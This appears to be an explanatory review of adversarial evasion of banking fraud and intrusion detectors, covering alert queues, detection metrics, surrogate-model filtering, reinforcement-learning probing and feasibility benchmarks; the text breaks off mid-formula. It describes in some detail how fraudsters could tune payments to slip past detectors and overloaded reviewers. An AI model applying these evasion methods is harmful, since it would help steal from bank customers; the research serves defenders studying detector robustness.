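# Adversarial evasion of fraud and intrusion detectors in banking, and the role of human analysts

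## How banks score payments and network activity, and when a person looks

Banks use machine-learning models to judge which payments may be fraudulent and which events on their computer networks may be part of an intrusion. Each model takes a record, such as a card payment or a connection between two machines, and returns a risk score. Software acts on most scores automatically. Staff review a small share of cases, usually those with high scores or with middling scores that the bank does not trust software to decide on.

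Fraudsters and intruders therefore want to keep the score low. Researchers call it evasion when someone shapes a payment or a connection so that an already trained detector passes it. They study it as part of adversarial machine learning, which covers deliberate attacks on learned models. How well evasion works in a real bank depends a good deal on what surrounds the model, including the rules that run before it and the number of people who read its alerts.

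### A card payment

The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*, a chapter of an open online textbook, divides a card issuer's controls into five layers, which a payment passes through in order. The first, the terminal layer, queries the issuer's server to check the card's status, the balance, the spending limit and, for chip cards, the PIN. The second applies transaction-blocking rules, which are if-then statements written by investigators. For example, one rule denies any internet payment to an unsecured website. Both layers must finish within milliseconds, and the blocking rules use only the information in the payment request. If no rule fires, the issuer authorises the payment.

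In this design the learned model runs only after that, once the system has added aggregated features to the record. The system computes these inputs from the customer's past and present transactions, and they include average spending, the number of purchases that day and the location of earlier purchases. The raw record holds an amount and a merchant, and the aggregated features make it possible to tell whether €400 is normal for this cardholder. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, point out that such features depend on how the account was used before, which limits what an attacker can do. A thief can choose the next payment but can't change the customer's earlier ones, and each fraudulent payment becomes part of the history used to score the next.

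Two layers score the enriched record. One applies scoring rules, which are again written by hand. The handbook's example rule gives a score of 0.95 to a payment that follows within an hour of one on another continent. The other layer is a data-driven model, a classifier trained on past transactions with known outcomes, which estimates the probability of fraud from many features at once. Investigators form the fifth layer. They open the alerts in a case-management tool, phone the cardholder, and mark the payment "genuine" or "fraudulent". The system then uses their verdicts as training data. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes the same loop at online merchants.

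In other systems, the score influences the decision on the payment itself. *ARMS* (2020) describes a system in which the score feeds into a list of rules, each of which can accept a payment, decline it or raise an alert. One rule might accept every payment with a score under 0.5, while another declines every payment above an amount considered risky. Both can apply to the same payment, so each rule has a priority. Staff can also switch rules on and off at any time. An attacker who has worked out only the model therefore still doesn't know the rules.

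*Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (Shen and Kurshan, 2020) describes a retail-bank process in which most alerts go first to the customer, through a mobile app or a message. A fraud specialist takes over when the customer does not answer or the transaction does not qualify for the automated path.

The timing of an analyst's review also depends on the channel. For card payments, according to *Graph Computing for Financial Crime and Fraud Detection* (2021), the bank processes alerts after it has approved or declined the payment. For wires, bill payments and other transfers, processing may take until the end of the business day or the transaction's own deadline. An analyst can therefore often still stop a wire, but money spent on a card may already be gone. The main benefit of reviewing a card payment is that the bank can block the card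 before the next purchase.

### A network event

On the security side, the raw record is a log entry. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) separates producing alerts from screening them. Intrusion detection systems and monitoring software on individual machines turn log entries into alerts. Other software then filters, ranks and groups the alerts for the security operations centre (SOC), the team that investigates them. Tier 1 analysts triage the alerts, Tier 2 analysts investigate and escalate incidents, and Tier 3 analysts do forensics and hunt for threats. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) defines alert triage as deciding whether an alert is justified and deserves further investigation or is a false positive.

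Companies rarely publish what happens inside their security operations centres (SOCs). *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, draws on unusual access to the SOC at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The research centre's network is deliberately open, so its numbers can't be taken as a bank's, but logged activity reaches a person by much the same route. One night in November 2021, an attacker got into a server through a misconfigured database and downloaded three files to it within two minutes. The attacker then used the server to scan at least 250 outside machines, which triggered one alert, and to make 1,069 login attempts over the web, which triggered 1,069 alerts. Nearly all of the alerts therefore concerned what the server did after the break-in. Analysts cut the server off, opened a ticket and confirmed that the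 download was malicious.

The centre's network monitor produced about 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022, or 24,000 to 134,000 a day, for a SOC of nine people. From 2020 a router handled some of them automatically, for instance by blocking an address, which is roughly the network counterpart of an automatic decline. About 0.01% of the alerts related to successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attacks, and 49% were benign triggers, where the rule fired correctly but the organisation had a good reason for the behaviour, such as keeping an outdated program to support an old system. Benign triggers are awkward for machine learning because the alert is technically right and the analyst is also right to close it.

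### Learning from known fraud and learning from normal behaviour

Detectors learn in two main ways. A supervised classifier trains on past events labelled as fraud or genuine, then estimates which label fits a new event. An anomaly detector in the narrow sense needs no labels; it models what most events look like and scores a new one by its distance from them. Nesvijevskaia, Ouillade and colleagues (2021), in *The accuracy versus interpretability trade-off in fraud detection model*, make the same distinction in their review of fraud management in banks.

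Each approach has a weakness that matters when there is an attacker. The classifier learns from labelled payments, and some frauds are labelled as genuine because nobody noticed them. Anomaly detection relies on fraud looking unusual, but Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, note that fraudsters try to imitate cardholders and that honest cardholders sometimes behave strangely, so the two groups overlap. They class supervised fraud classifiers as a type of anomaly detection. That broad definition is useful here because an attacker faces a score that ranks events by risk in either case.

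### Why most alerts are false

Because fraud is rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alerts. For example, if 0.1% of 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent, a detector that catches 80% of the frauds and flags 1% of the genuine payments raises 800 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Genuine | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
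| Total | 10,790 | 989,210 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of frauds that raise an alert, here 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. Precision is the share of alerts that are frauds, here 800 out of 10,790, or about 7%. An investigator who reviews every alert finds about 12 false alarms for each fraud.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is useless here. The detector's accuracy is 99.0%, but a program that caught no fraud because it approved every payment would reach 99.9%.

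Better recall would barely help the investigator. If the detector caught every fraud but still flagged 1% of genuine payments, precision would rise only to 9%. If it stayed at 80% recall but flagged only 0.1% of genuine payments, precision would rise to 44%. For network security, Axelsson (1999) similarly argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detection system.

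Both measures depend on the threshold, the score above which the bank raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more fraud but usually lowers precision. Plotting precision against recall for every possible threshold gives the precision-recall curve, and the area under it, PR-AUC, measures the quality of the ranking on a scale from 0 to 1. Random ranking would score about 0.001 in the example, the same as the fraud rate. Many papers instead report the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate. Random ranking scores 0.5 on this measure. A false-positive rate of 1% looks excellent on the ROC curve, even if it gives investigators many false alerts to review. Nesvijevskaia and colleagues therefore find precision-recall measures generally better suited to rare events.

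### The queue sets the threshold

If the bank in the example has staff for 2,000 alerts, the other 8,790 go unread, and the detector's official threshold no longer determines what gets through. Carcillo and colleagues worked with card data from Worldline, a payments company, in which about 0.2% of transactions were fraudulent. Their system raised 100 alerts a day, a number set by cost and how the work was organised, and they judged it by its precision within those top alerts. Under such a rule, a fraudulent payment can look suspicious and still escape review if it ranks 101st or lower.

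The cut-off then moves with the day's traffic, so a score that leads to a phone call on a quiet day may be too low for review on a busy one. At banks that keep a fixed threshold, alerts can exceed the number that analysts can review. Shen and Kurshan report that the surplus is dropped or sometimes added to a backlog, and that the dropped share can run well over 30% of capacity in bad periods. They offer this figure as an illustration from practice and give no data to support it. If it is roughly right, some frauds succeed even though the detector correctly flagged them. *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) recommends choosing the threshold based on operational constraints and risk tolerance instead of fixing one cut-off for all periods.

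SOCs can work the same way. Uetz and colleagues propose that analysts take alerts in descending order of risk until their time runs out. Their scores draw on context. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outbound traffic may each mean little, but on one machine within one day they suggest malware. Across eight datasets, from one company network and four test environments, a combination of five such scoring rules reached an average area under the ROC curve of 0.92, against 0.72 for ranking by severity level. This is a much better ordering, but the area under the curve alone doesn't show how many of the first hundred alerts would be real, for the reason given in the payment example.

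Some firms use two thresholds and send only the cases between them to people. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes this setup at a large online merchant, whose model scored transactions from 0 to 1,000. The merchant automatically approved transactions scoring under 500 (82.1% of the total) and rejected those scoring 617 or more (3.2%). Analysts reviewed the 14.7% in between. Separate heuristics also sent them some transactions from outside that range, equal to 6.2% of the dataset, so even a transaction with a very low score could be reviewed.

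For each case, the analysts saw the addresses, the items, the location of the internet connection and the history of the card or account. They could approve, reject, or escalate to a senior colleague, who might contact the customer. Amarasinghe and colleagues then tested whether explanations of the score improved these decisions and found no evidence that they did. Because of the band, evasion can mean either reaching an analyst or avoiding review altogether. A fraudulent transaction that scores 650 must lose 34 points to reach an analyst, who may still reject it, and 151 points to be approved without review. The percentages are for a merchant, and a card issuer that reads 100 alerts a day works on a very different scale.

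### Evasion, poisoning and what the attacker knows

An evasion attack changes the input to a detector, while a poisoning attack changes the detector itself by influencing the data the bank uses to train or retrain it. The US standards agency NIST (2025) places poisoning in the training stage and evasion in the deployment stage. Lunghi and colleagues consider evasion the more pressing danger in fraud detection. They argue that training data is generally not accessible online, and that even many fraudsters working together would struggle to inject enough transactions to matter among the huge number a live system processes. They do not test this claim about volume. Even without an attack on the training data, a fraud can enter the next training set with the wrong label if the bank dropped its alert.

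Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper they first presented in 2013, gave evasion an early formal treatment. Earlier work had covered linear classifiers and a limited family of others; theirs extended to non-linear ones such as neural networks. They describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, and write the attack as an optimisation problem:

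$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}$$

Here $x^0$ is the malicious input the attacker would ideally send, $g$ is the detector's score, and $d$ measures how far the altered version $x$ departs from the original. The limit $d_{\max}$ is the most change the attacker can accept. In fraud, such changes often cost the attacker money, since a smaller theft may score lower but is also worth less. Biggio and colleagues add that an attacker gains little by stopping just below the threshold, because the defender can defeat such attempts with a slight adjustment. The attacker therefore seeks the lowest score possible within the limit. Where the threshold depends on the length of a queue, it moves even when nobody intends a defence, which gives the attacker more reason to aim well below it.

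The attacker's knowledge comes in three levels:

- **White-box:** the attacker knows the detector fully, including its features and its trained parameters, and can compute $g$ directly. Biggio and colleagues call this perfect knowledge.
- **Grey-box:** the attacker knows part of it. In the limited-knowledge case of Biggio and colleagues, the attacker knows the features and the type of model but has neither the trained model nor its training data. The attacker collects similar data, trains a surrogate model (an imitation of the detector) and minimises the surrogate's score in place of the real one.
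- **Black-box:** the attacker starts with no knowledge of the detector and can only submit inputs and observe what happens to them.

Lunghi and colleagues warn that the division between white-box and black-box attacks can mislead, since an attacker may know a model's structure but not its parameters, or have seen some of the training data without knowing which model the bank uses. Even an attacker who knows the model completely may still not know the hand-written rules around it, or how many alerts the bank's investigators will review that day.

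## How attackers copy or probe a fraud detector

Few attackers can compute a bank's fraud score themselves, but researchers have studied two ways around this. An attacker can build an imitation of the detector, called a surrogate model, and test payments on it privately, or can send payments to the bank and learn from the ones that go through. Building a surrogate requires data that banks guard closely, while testing payments on the bank itself uses up stolen cards. The best-known evasion attacks come from research on image classifiers, and much of what works on images fails on payments.

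### Why attacks on images do not carry over

In the standard attack on an image classifier, the attacker starts with a photograph that the classifier labels correctly and calculates how slightly lightening or darkening each pixel would change the classifier's score. These rates of change make up the gradient. The attacker then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that moves the score toward a wrong label. The photograph looks the same to a person, but the classifier now mislabels it. The method works because the pixels are the classifier's input and the attacker can set each one freely.

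Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020), in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, knew of no earlier work that applied image-style evasion algorithms to fraud detection, and they explain why applying them is hard. A bank customer submits only an amount, a time and a recipient, but the model scores a fuller record that includes aggregated features added by the bank. An image-style algorithm works on this fuller record and returns new aggregates that would pass. The attacker must then find a payment that produces exactly those aggregates when the bank adds it to the victim's history, and often no such payment exists.

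For example, suppose the victim made four payments in the past week, worth €400 in total. A fraudulent payment of €2,500 raises the weekly count to five, the sum to €2,900 and the mean to €580. If the algorithm outputs a count of five, a sum of €2,900 and a mean of €150, no payment can produce those values, because five payments with a mean of €150 add up to €750. The attacker also can't bring the weekly sum below €400, because the victim has already spent that much.

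Carminati and colleagues also tested image-style attacks without this obstacle. They assumed an insider who could write aggregated records straight into the bank's system, which no outside fraudster can do, and ran three published algorithms against a neural network. Two of them got 98% and 99% of the altered frauds past it, and the third got only 12% past. They then gave the altered records to a random forest, a model that takes the majority vote of many decision trees, trained on the same data and features. The forest misclassified 16% of the records from each of the two stronger attacks and 9% from the third, so even this insider would usually fail against a different model. Even these results required large changes to the features.

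In their 2023 paper, Lunghi and colleagues list further difficulties for attackers. Neither customers nor fraudsters can see some of the model's inputs, such as the average number of recent frauds at a payment terminal. Stolen cards cost money. Feedback is late and unreliable, because an investigator may still block the card after a payment goes through. The bank also keeps updating its model as customers' habits change, so what an attacker learned last month may no longer hold. An attacker working on a live stream of payments also has to decide at each moment whether to act, without knowing whether a better moment will come.

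Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) point out in *FRAUD-RLA* that a fraudulent payment, unlike an altered photograph, does not have to look innocent to a person, because investigators read only the few payments that the detector rates most suspicious. This helps the fraudster, since even a payment that any analyst would find absurd can succeed if no analyst reads it.

### A surrogate that filters payments

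In the attack that Carminati and colleagues designed, the attacker proposes an ordinary payment, computes the aggregates it would produce, and runs the surrogate on them. The attacker discards the payment if the surrogate labels it as fraud and otherwise sends it to the bank. Because the attacker starts from a payment that someone could make, instead of working backwards from aggregates, the aggregates are always possible. The attacker can vary only the amount and the timing, however, because the money has to go to an account that the victim has never paid before.

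The attack assumes that the attacker has a set of bank transactions on which to train the surrogate, can see the victim's payments for at least the past month, and can make payments in the victim's name. Carminati and colleagues consider the first condition the hardest to meet, because banks rarely release their data. The other two require the attacker to have already compromised the victim's device or login. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues object that this takes much more work than stealing or cloning a card, which limits how many such attacks anyone could run. Other research nevertheless assumes such access. In one strategy in *FRAUDability* (2023), the attacker trains a model on the victim's past transactions to predict the next amount, and then makes a payment of that size.

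The data were online banking transactions from one banking group. The older set held 548,833 transactions from January 2012 to August 2013, the newer one 470,801 from October 2014 to February 2015, and each covered more than 50,000 customers. Both sets contained only genuine transactions, so the researchers added synthetic frauds, about 1% of the total, which they designed with the bank's experts to follow two familiar schemes. In one, the criminal logs in with stolen credentials from another device. In the other, malware redirects a transfer that the victim is making.

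The researchers trained six detectors on the newer data from October to January, then tested them on the attacks in February. Four were standard classifiers: a random forest, a neural network, a logistic regression and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees differently from a random forest. The fifth was an active-learning system, which ranks transactions for an analyst and trains a random forest on the analyst's answers. The sixth, Banksealer, scores payments against a profile of each customer and was in use at the partner bank. Each detector flagged the 1% of transactions with the highest scores, because the researchers estimated that a bank has the staff to inspect about that many each month.

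The simulated attacker planned 1,600 frauds in each of three scenarios: 20 payments of €2,500 per victim, 10 of €10,000, or 5 of €15,000. The researchers picked victims at random and averaged the results over ten runs.

The black-box attacker knows nothing about the detector and never probes the bank to see how it responds, but does have an old dataset. In the experiment, this attacker trained a random forest on the 2012–2013 transactions as a surrogate for the detector, using different aggregates from the bank's. The table gives the black-box results, with the three scenarios ordered from the smallest payments to the largest. The second column shows how many of the ordinary synthetic frauds each detector missed in validation, before any evasion attempts.

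| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Evasion rate, by scenario | Attacks detected, by scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 4% | 63%, 60%, 62% | 93%, 84%, 68% |
| Neural network | 13% | 85%, 89%, 88% | 44%, 27%, 22% |
| XGBoost | 6% | 80%, 84%, 87% | 69%, 49%, 26% |
| Logistic regression | 54% | 100%, 99%, 98% | 0%, 1%, 5% |
| Active learning | 10% | 54%, 71%, 84% | 100%, 83%, 36% |
| Banksealer | 88% | 95%, 81%, 75% | 6%, 20%, 26% |

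The abstract gives an evasion rate "ranging from 60% to 100%". The 60% is for the random forest. The active-learning system did better in the small-payment scenario, where 54% of payments passed. Its evasion rate was 45%, the lowest in the study, against an attacker who had more recent data.

Banksealer, a system in real use, had already missed 88% of the ordinary synthetic frauds (second column), so the surrogate may have contributed very little to its result of 75% to 95%. Carminati and colleagues explain that they could not tune Banksealer like the other models and kept the settings of the bank's analysts, who mainly distrusted payments from abroad. Logistic regression was also weak before the attack. The attack made the greatest difference to the detectors that had been good. The random forest, for example, missed 4% of ordinary frauds and about 60% of the filtered ones.

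Some of this evasion probably comes from the fixed number of alerts. The attacker sent roughly 800 to 1,100 frauds in each scenario, and genuine payments could also take up places in the top 1%.

### Escaping once and escaping every time

An evasion rate of 62% describes single payments, but a thief who makes several payments from one account needs all of them to go undetected. Carminati and colleagues therefore also report the share of attacks detected. They define an attack as all the payments against one victim and count it as detected if any of those payments is flagged.

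In the high-value scenario, the attacker planned five payments per victim. The surrogate cleared 69.7% of them, or about 3.5 per victim, and the random forest passed 62% of those. If each payment's chance were independent of the others, the share of attacks that escaped entirely would be about

$$0.62^{3.5} \approx 0.19$$

In the study, the forest detected 68% of the attacks, so 32% escaped. The gap between the predicted and observed escape rates is wider in relative terms in the scenario with 20 small payments. There, the attacker sent about 12 payments per victim, and 7% of attacks escaped, while independence would predict fewer than 1%.

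Two things could explain the difference. First, payments from the same account share a history, so they tend to pass or fail together. If a customer often makes large transfers to new recipients, all the fraudulent payments from that account look more normal. Second, the number of payments varied between victims. When the surrogate cleared only one or two, the detector had fewer chances to catch the fraud, and the cases it missed raise the average. The published averages don't show how much each factor contributed.

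The reported losses suggest that the evasion rate overstates the attacker's success. At €15,000 per payment, the €8.1 million lost to attacks on the random forest comes to about 540 of the some 1,115 payments the attacker sent, or 48%, compared with an evasion rate of 62%. In the small-payment scenario, the same calculation gives 28% instead of 63%. The study's formula averages the share of payments that pass for each victim, so a victim with one successful payment counts as much as a victim with fifteen payments, most of which failed. The amount lost is a better measure of how much attempted theft would succeed, and in the high-value scenario it was about a third of the €24 million planned.

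Carminati and colleagues conclude that the attack is unlikely to succeed against a random forest, which detects about two in three attacks even in the attacker's best black-box scenario. Against logistic regression, the attacker faces almost no risk of detection, so the researchers consider the choice of detector crucial.

### How much the attacker's knowledge adds

The study compares attackers with four levels of knowledge. The first is the black-box attacker, and the second, "black-box with data", has the transactions the bank used to train its detector. The grey-box attacker has only the old dataset but knows how the bank computes its features, and the white-box attacker knows everything.

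The two middle levels of knowledge barely helped the attacker. The random forest let through 60% to 63% of payments from the black-box attacker, 57% to 59% from the one with the bank's data, and 52% to 65% from the grey-box one. Knowing the features did help against the active-learning system, where the evasion rate rose from 54–84% to 64–90%. Carminati and colleagues conclude that neither the dataset nor the features help an attacker much on their own.

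The black-box attacker started with a large advantage because the surrogate was trained on old data from the same bank, so secrecy may protect a bank more than this result suggests. The researchers acknowledge that they could test transfer only within one institution, and a surrogate trained on another bank's customers might do much worse. They also note that real banks have more training data and retrain periodically, so the experiment may underestimate real defences.

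The white-box attacker's evasion rate was 100% against every detector in every scenario, because the surrogate was the detector itself. Once the attacker filters cautiously enough, a payment that passes in rehearsal also passes in the attack. The share of payments left after filtering is more informative. In the high-value scenario, the attacker could send only 32% of the planned payments past the random forest, against 97% for logistic regression. The white-box attacker stole €7.7 million from the bank with the random forest, slightly less than the black-box attacker's €8.1 million, but was never caught. With logistic regression, the bank lost €23.2 million, nearly everything the attacker had planned to take.

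### Probing by trial and error

An attacker without bank data can still learn from the bank's responses. Researchers model this with reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent takes actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more rewards. Here the agent is the fraudster and each action is a payment.

Mead, Lewris and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Fraud in Adversarial Environments*, built an early and very small version at the University of Virginia, with guidance from the bank Capital One. The state is the number of small payments and the number of large payments already made on a stolen card. The agent chooses whether the next payment is small or large. A successful small payment earns 5 and a large one 50, amounts taken from the 25th and 75th percentiles of real frauds. The first payment on each card costs 50, the price of obtaining the card. A declined payment earns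 nothing and ends the card's use. Each card is limited to five payments because 84% of the compromised accounts in the data lasted no longer than that. Making only small payments therefore loses money, since five of them earn 25 and the card costs 50.

The classifier was built from nearly 86 million real card transactions from a major financial institution, but it used only three inputs and ranked payments poorly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.64. The agent found the best strategy against a fixed threshold fairly quickly within a run of 200 stolen cards. Mead and colleagues then changed the threshold at random during training. The agent captured less of the available money when they changed it every 64 cards, and less again at every 32 and every 16. Changing it more often than every 16 cards did not clearly reduce the agent's share further. A threshold that moves with the alert queue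 might have a similar effect, though its changes may be smaller or easier to predict than random ones.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Adversarial Learning in a Financial Environment* (El-Awady, 2021) applies a method that safety engineers use to search simulations for the most likely way a system, such as a self-driving car, could fail. The paper tests a simplified card-fraud system that combines business rules with a linear classifier based on past payments. An agent learns the most probable path to a failure, which here means a successful fraud. El-Awady then relates that path to the classifier's limits and discusses which further business rules would block it. A bank could use the agent to test its own system and find such a path before a criminal does.

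FRAUD-RLA, the attack of Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, drops the assumption that the fraudster can see the victim's history. They divide the features of a transaction into three groups. The attacker chooses $x_c$, such as the amount; knows but can't change $x_k$, such as fixed properties of the card; and neither knows nor controls $x_u$, which usually includes the aggregates. The fraud engine $f$ combines a trained classifier with a rule that rejects extreme values, and returns 1 if either one objects and 0 if the payment passes. The agent sees $x_k$, chooses $x_c$, and receives a reward of 1 for a payment that passes and 0 otherwise. Over $T$ attempts it tries to maximise

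$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(1 - f\left(x_c^{(t)}, x_k^{(t)}, x_u^{(t)}\right)\right)$$

In reinforcement-learning terms, the state is the full transaction, the agent observes part of it, and each episode is a single payment. The agent samples payments from a probability distribution, then shifts that distribution towards the kinds of payment that got past the detector.

The sum counts failures from the first attempt onwards, so a method that finds a perfect strategy only after wasting thousands of cards scores badly. An attacker on an image classifier can usually send many harmless queries before the real attack, while a fraudster is judged on every payment. The agent therefore has to balance trying new kinds of payment against repeating what has worked.

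The researchers compared FRAUD-RLA with mimicry, in which the attacker has a sample of mostly genuine transactions and imitates them. They tested the two attacks on simulated card payments, a public dataset of real European card transactions from 2013, and purely artificial data. On the simulated payments, the share of successful frauds depended heavily on the type of classifier and on which aggregates the attacker could set.

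| Aggregates hidden from the attacker | Random forest: first 300, first 4,000 attempts | Best mimicry | Neural network: first 300, first 4,000 attempts | Best mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15%, 75% | 86% | 72%, 89% | 90% |
| Terminal | 12%, 53% | 57% | 64%, 91% | 60% |
| Customer | 32%, 74% | 66% | 79%, 92% | 75% |
| Both | 24%, 28% | 26% | 80%, 97% | 33% |

The last row is closest to the situation of a thief who has a stolen card but no access to its history. Against the neural network, the attack nearly always worked. Against the random forest, it succeeded 28% of the time after 4,000 attempts, compared with 24% in its first 300, so it learned almost nothing. The forest had missed 18% of ordinary frauds in the same data, so most of the 28% may not be due to learning. The two models had performed almost identically on ordinary frauds, with recall of 82% for the forest and 81%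 for the neural network. A bank that chose between two such models on recall alone would miss how much they differ in resistance to attack. Carminati and colleagues, using different data and a different attack, also found a random forest much harder to evade than a neural network.

Results on the other data were mixed. With the real card transactions, FRAUD-RLA got past the random forest in 91% of attempts when it controlled every feature, and in 64% to 69% when it controlled only a quarter of them. However, the dataset's publisher had replaced nearly all the original features with mathematical mixtures of them, and the researchers chose at random which of these the attacker controlled. On two of the artificial datasets, mimicry clearly did better than FRAUD-RLA when the attacker controlled every feature, but the random forest stopped almost everything from either attack when the attacker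 controlled only a quarter.

### What failed attempts would cost

At these success rates, the agent loses many cards. In the first row of the table, against the random forest, a 15% success rate over 300 attempts means 45 successes and 255 failures. By 4,000 attempts, the agent has 3,000 successes and 1,000 failures. In the last row, it has about 1,120 successes and 2,880 failures by the same point, and is still losing cards nearly as fast as at the start. At Mead and colleagues' price for a stolen card, the first 255 failures would cost 12,750.

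FRAUD-RLA doesn't make the attacker pay for cards. A declined payment earns zero reward, the same as doing nothing, and the simulation supplies another transaction for the next attempt. The reward also ignores the amount, so a payment of €1 counts as much as one of €1,000. An agent that had to pay for cards and make a profit might choose different payments or find that probing a random forest isn't worth it.

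The simulated fraudster also learns immediately whether a payment counted as fraud. In 2023 Lunghi and colleagues had themselves described delayed feedback as a serious obstacle. They noted that an attacker with unlimited cards could get around it by using each card only once while studying the detector, and they asked how many cards a realistic attacker would need. The 2025 experiments limit the number of attempts but allow a nearly unlimited supply of cards. Their results suggest that an attacker would need a few hundred cards against a weak neural network, and that perhaps no realistic number would be enough against a random forest with hidden aggregates.

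The training data was also easier, because the researchers balanced frauds and genuine payments in all three datasets. Classifying balanced data is very different from finding one fraud in a thousand and choosing the top 1% for review. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues write that FRAUD-RLA is no immediate threat to any real system, partly because a fraudster can pay only so often without raising an alarm.

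### Whether an attack on one model works on another

Surrogate attacks depend on transferability, the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool another. Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, report the most striking figure for card fraud. They trained a logistic regression and a random forest on the same public set of European card payments from 2013, which contains 492 frauds among 284,807 transactions. They then attacked the logistic regression with full knowledge of it, using the fast gradient sign method, an image-style attack that takes one step:

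$$x^* = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original record, $y$ is its true label, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $J$ measures how wrong the model's answer is. The formula moves every feature up or down by the same amount $\epsilon$, whichever increases $J$.

The attack cut the logistic regression's recall from 92% to 56%. Larger steps had no further effect. The random forest, which had caught 95% of frauds before the attack, also missed 34 of the 36 frauds (94%) that had got past the logistic regression.

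That percentage covers only records that had already fooled one model. The test set had roughly 100 frauds, so the attack got about a third of them past both models. Fok and colleagues suggest that the shared training data gave the two models similar decision boundaries. Without a test of random changes of the same size, though, it is unclear how much of the effect is due to transfer and how much to a forest failing on any record far from its training data.

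The attack changed most features substantially. In the example that Fok and colleagues print, the payment amount fell from 19.73 to 17.53, which nobody would notice. But the attack also shifted the 28 principal components, the mixtures that conceal the original features, by the same 2.2, and one of them went from −0.15 to −2.35. No customer can set a principal component. The attack shows that the classifiers are fragile as mathematical functions, but it does not show whether any payment could produce the altered records. Benchmarks such as *FraudBench* (2026) have since taken up this question of test protocol.

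The 94% result is hard to interpret next to the 16% that Carminati and colleagues measured for image-style attacks on bank data. In both studies, the target was a random forest and the surrogate was trained on the same data as the target, so shared data can't explain the difference. The studies differed in their surrogates (a logistic regression in one, a neural network in the other), their features and the size of the changes, and neither varied these one at a time.

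Research on images suggests that no single transfer rate holds for every pair of models. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compares 60 detectors of faked images in 3,540 pairings of surrogate and target for each attack. Transfer rose when the two shared an architecture or training data, but which kind of similarity mattered most depended on the attack. A target could show a low rate with one surrogate and still be vulnerable to attacks built on another. If fraud detectors behave the same way, which nobody has tested on this scale, a bank can't rely on the 16%. The 94% isn't a reliable forecast either. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of trustworthy AI in finance, treats such transfer between different kinds of model as a general weakness of card-fraud detection, but one pair of models and 36 payments is thin evidence for that claim.

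## Which evasive transactions are possible, and which defences reduce them

Fok and colleagues caused a random forest to misclassify altered records, but did not show that any real payment could produce those records. Researchers call altered records feasible examples if they obey the rules of the data and could exist in the bank's systems. A bank needs to know how many altered records are feasible and how many of those its detector would let through.

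*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies that introduced attacks on models of tabular data (data in rows and columns). It sorts the rules that limit how an attacker can alter a record into three kinds. Structural rules govern single fields, such as requiring an age to lie within a range or a card to have one type. Dependencies link several fields, as when total debt must equal the sum of a mortgage and card debts. Mutability rules specify which fields an attacker can change, and researchers usually write them as a mutability mask, a list that marks each field as changeable or fixed.

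Whether a feature can be changed depends more on the attacker than on the data. Many people have a spotless credit history, so a loan application with one is feasible, but a borrower with a bad history can't edit the credit bureau's file.

All 53 studies measured how often the attack fooled the model, and 44 imposed feasibility rules. Structural rules appeared in 38 studies, mutability rules in 33 and dependency rules in 28, but only 13 studies enforced all three. Most published success rates were therefore measured for attackers with more freedom than a real one would have. Only five studies concerned finance.

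### A loan whose numbers must agree

*FraudBench*, a benchmark from August 2026, measures how much these rules matter by running the same attack on the same model with and without them. Its clearest case uses loans from Lending Club, a US company that matched borrowers with lenders online. Each record holds the loan amount, the interest rate, the term and the monthly instalment, and the first three fix the fourth:

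$$\text{instalment} = \frac{L \, r(1+r)^t}{(1+r)^t - 1}$$

Here $L$ is the amount, $r$ the monthly interest rate and $t$ the number of months. A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of about 332. Suppose an attacker finds that the model would approve the loan if the instalment were 300. Changing only that field to 300 produces an invalid record, and any program that recomputes the instalment will detect the error. If the borrower asks for 9,000 instead, the instalment becomes about 299 and the record is valid.

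The benchmark compares four protocols, which differ only in how they treat the rules:

- Protocol A lets the attack change any feature and ignores the rules.
- Protocol B takes the records from A and discards the invalid ones afterwards.
- Protocol C1 repairs the record after every step of the attack, so that the search continues from the repaired version.
- Protocol C2 does the same, and also blocks changes to features that the attacker can't control.

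The attack is a constrained version of projected gradient descent, which applies the image-style method in many small steps. Under C1, each step has the form

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{\mathcal{G}}\left(\operatorname{Proj}_{\epsilon}\left(x^{(k)} + \Delta^{(k)}, \, x\right)\right)$$

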